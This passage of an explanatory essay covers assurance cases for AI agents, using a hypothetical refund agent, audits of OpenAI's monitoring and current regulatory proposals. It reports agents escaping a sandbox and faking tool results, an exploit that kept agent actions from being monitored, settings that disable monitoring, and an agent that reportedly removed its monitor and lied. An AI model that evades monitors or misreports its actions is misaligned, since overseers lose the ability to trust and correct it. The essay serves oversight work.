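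A compliance checklist is less demanding than an assurance case because it records only whether a safeguard exists. The shop can tick "a person approves refunds above $200" even if its supervisor approves every request. In an assurance case, the shop must give reasons to think that she stops enough bad refunds. It can use a proof as evidence, but it must also justify the proof's assumptions, and a reasonable reader may find that justification unconvincing.

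### A case for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's top claim is that this version of the agent is acceptably safe to handle up to 10,000 refund conversations a day. The owners also have to say what they would accept. They might tolerate a few unjustified refunds a month and a small share of misleading messages, but practically no leaks of customer data. With invented test results, the case could look like this:

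| Sub-claim | Evidence | Status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 goes out without an approval of that order and amount (rule 1) | Proof about the payment gate, the code that checks each refund | Proved, if every payment passes through the gate | The agent finds another way to pay |
| Refunds go only to the original payment method (rule 2) | Proof about the same gate | Proved, on the same condition | The order record is wrong |
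| Customer data goes only to that customer (rule 3) | Provenance rule on every email; 3,000 attack conversations without a leak | Rule proved; leak rate in tests statistically bounded | Somebody else reads the customer's email |
| Few conversations mislead the customer (rule 4) | Random sample of 1,000 conversations | Statistically bounded | Readers miss subtle lies |
| The supervisor refuses most unjustified refunds | 60 planted requests | Statistically bounded | She recognises the planted requests |
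| These five claims cover the harms that matter | Staff review and past complaints | Judged | A harm that nobody listed |

The first two claims depend on complete mediation, which Dafny cannot verify. Engineers have to judge whether it holds by inspecting the network settings and trying to bypass the gate, even though the rest is proved.

For rule 3, the monitor tracks which records each email may depend on, and the tests look for mistakes in that tracking. With no leaks in 3,000 independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.1% for attacks like those tested. This limit is about a million times higher than the one in a billion that the shop might want.

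The bound for rule 4 has to allow for the reader's mistakes. Suppose a reader finds four misleading conversations in the sample of 1,000. The 95% upper limit on the share she would flag is then 0.91%. To measure her error, the shop also mixes in 100 conversations that it knows to be misleading, and she finds 80 of them. Her true detection rate could be as low as 72%, so the limit on misleading conversations becomes

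0.91% / 0.72 ≈ 1.3%,

or roughly 130 a day. Because this combines two 95% limits, the overall confidence is at least 90%. The calculation also assumes that the planted lies are as hard to spot as real ones, which is doubtful if the shop's own staff invented them.

To test the supervisor, the shop should now plant unjustified claims, such as one with a photograph of somebody else's torn armchair. It should stop planting refunds to the wrong card, since the gate already refuses those. If she refuses 51 of 60 planted claims, the 95% upper limit on her miss rate is about 25%. If ten unjustified requests reach her each month, the shop should budget for paying two or three of them.

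These results don't combine into one probability that the agent is safe. The last sub-claim has no number, and it is the one affected by the specification gap, because the four rules may leave out something the shop cares about.

Rule 4 has the loosest bound, but rule 3 is the most serious weakness given what is at stake. Suppose a customer has left her husband and he can still open the email account on her order. If the agent emailed her new home address to that account, the provenance rule would allow it because the account is the one on record, and no number of clean tests would reveal the problem. The shop could do more by changing `read_order` so that it never returned home addresses. The agent then could not pass one on from the shop's records. The shop could prove this about a few lines of code, and the proof would give more assurance than another 3,000 tests.

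### What an outsider would need to check the case

The shop wrote this case about its own agent and wants to use the agent, so an outsider has good reason to check it.

A useful first step would be to publish the formal rules. The flaw in the retail rule that accepted a stranger's gift card is visible only in the code, and an English summary could easily have hidden it.

An outsider also needs to know that nobody has edited the traces. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed governance framework for agents, includes cryptographic tracing. A common cryptographic method is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any record into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two records with the same one. Each new fingerprint also covers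 the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record. If the shop sends its latest fingerprint to an auditor every night, it cannot later change or delete an older record without the auditor's copy ceasing to match. But the chain would also have preserved the faked tool results in the Hugging Face transcripts.

Measurements of reviewer error are harder to supply, partly because a miss rate applies only to the actions a reviewer sees. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor caught 90% of the misbehaviour in eligible traffic, and misbehaviour was equally common elsewhere, it would catch about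 68% to 85% of all misbehaviour. OpenAI was expanding the system, so its current coverage is probably higher.

Random sampling can reveal what a reviewer misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first filter that looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a second reviewer a random 5% of the activity that this filter clears. If the second reviewer found three real problems in that sample and missed none, the filter would have missed about 60 in total. OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the filter and go straight to the second reviewer, so this sample does not measure misses there. The shop could likewise send its supervisor a random sample of the refunds below $200 that nobody normally reviews.

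Replaying a known incident is easier but provides less evidence about unfamiliar attacks. When OpenAI ran the recorded Hugging Face activity through its expanded monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a live escape in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The live escape is better evidence, but one detection cannot establish how often the monitors miss escapes, because unnoticed escapes are not counted.

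The shop also has to update the case when the system changes. After a model update, the proofs for rules 1 and 2 still hold, but the shop has to repeat the attack tests for rule 3 and draw a new sample for rule 4. It can collect 1,000 conversations within hours, but reading them at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. The supervisor may also need new tests, because the new model might write more persuasive requests. If the shop adds a tool, it has to check again that every payment passes through the gate.

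Finally, an outside reviewer needs access. In the METR and Redwood review, one researcher from each organisation had three weeks of access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. A company's own assurance case could easily have missed these problems and treated the monitor as reliable.

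The public can check much less. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose the redacted information. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

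More access of this kind may follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to give evaluators access similar to employees'. But the industry had not agreed on basic standards for such evaluations by late September, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Without shared standards, two evaluators with the same access could apply quite different tests.

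### What companies and governments ask for

Several companies and public bodies now ask for parts of an assurance case. None seems to require a formal proof about an agent or to set a maximum miss rate for the people and models that review its actions.

OpenAI has come closest to asking for a full safety case. On 28 September 2026 it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

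The accompanying guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall (a low miss rate) and a system that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block further progress. This is a step towards measured oversight, although nobody can audit "high recall" without a number. The guidelines cover only training, so they would not apply to the shop's use of a finished model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that they would be enough but thought that full implementation would put developers far ahead of current practice.

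OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process by 18 November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The document names an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board to review and oversee these decisions, so this is not yet an outside check.

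Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that every company show it has adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how this would be enforced, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

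Illinois has gone further by making outside audits compulsory for frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

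The auditor has to examine whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. This is closer to a compliance checklist than an assurance case. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer might follow its framework faithfully without showing that it makes the developer's models safe. Still, an auditor with legal backing and technical expertise could expose false claims that an internal review would miss.

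The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 also includes an external auditor. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Singapore's proposals for financial firms are more relevant to the refund agent, because they concern agents that act inside a company's systems. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, together with banks and technology firms, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework sets out how firms can authorise an agent's actions, send some to a person and record decisions before the actions are carried out. The shop's payment gate, approval step and traces do roughly the same jobs.

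SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations. A bank could also build every checkpoint without knowing how often its reviewers catch a bad payment. Wei You Pan argues in his letter to The Business Times that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. That is reasonable, but an assurance case should then present the checkpoint as a way to assign responsibility, not as protection against bad payments.

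Three US federal agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of very capable AI systems. The agencies urge operators to attack their own controls before relying on them and to route agents' necessary network access through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The gateway would help with complete mediation, though the agencies do not ask for proof that nothing can bypass it.

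### Published cases

A complete, published assurance case for a deployed AI agent is hard to find, although companies may well have unpublished ones. Researchers have published cases for narrower systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites one for SMIRK, a machine-learning component that helps a car brake for pedestrians. A safety claim is much easier to state for a component with a single task than for an agent that can run any command.

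Companies publish descriptions of their safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has described how it runs persistent agents with sandboxes, automated review, separate agent identities and monitoring. Such a description can supply evidence for an assurance case, but readers also need the claims, the measured error rates and the remaining doubts.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes something closer to an assurance case. Its method generates test scenarios from formal descriptions of an industry, including its regulations, so the tests depend less on what a tester happens to think of. One example requirement is that an agent never approves a loan that would put the applicant above the permitted debt-to-income ratio. Simulations can show how often an agent tries to break that rule, but a bank with reliable figures for income and debt could also enforce it in code,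 as the shop does with the payment method.
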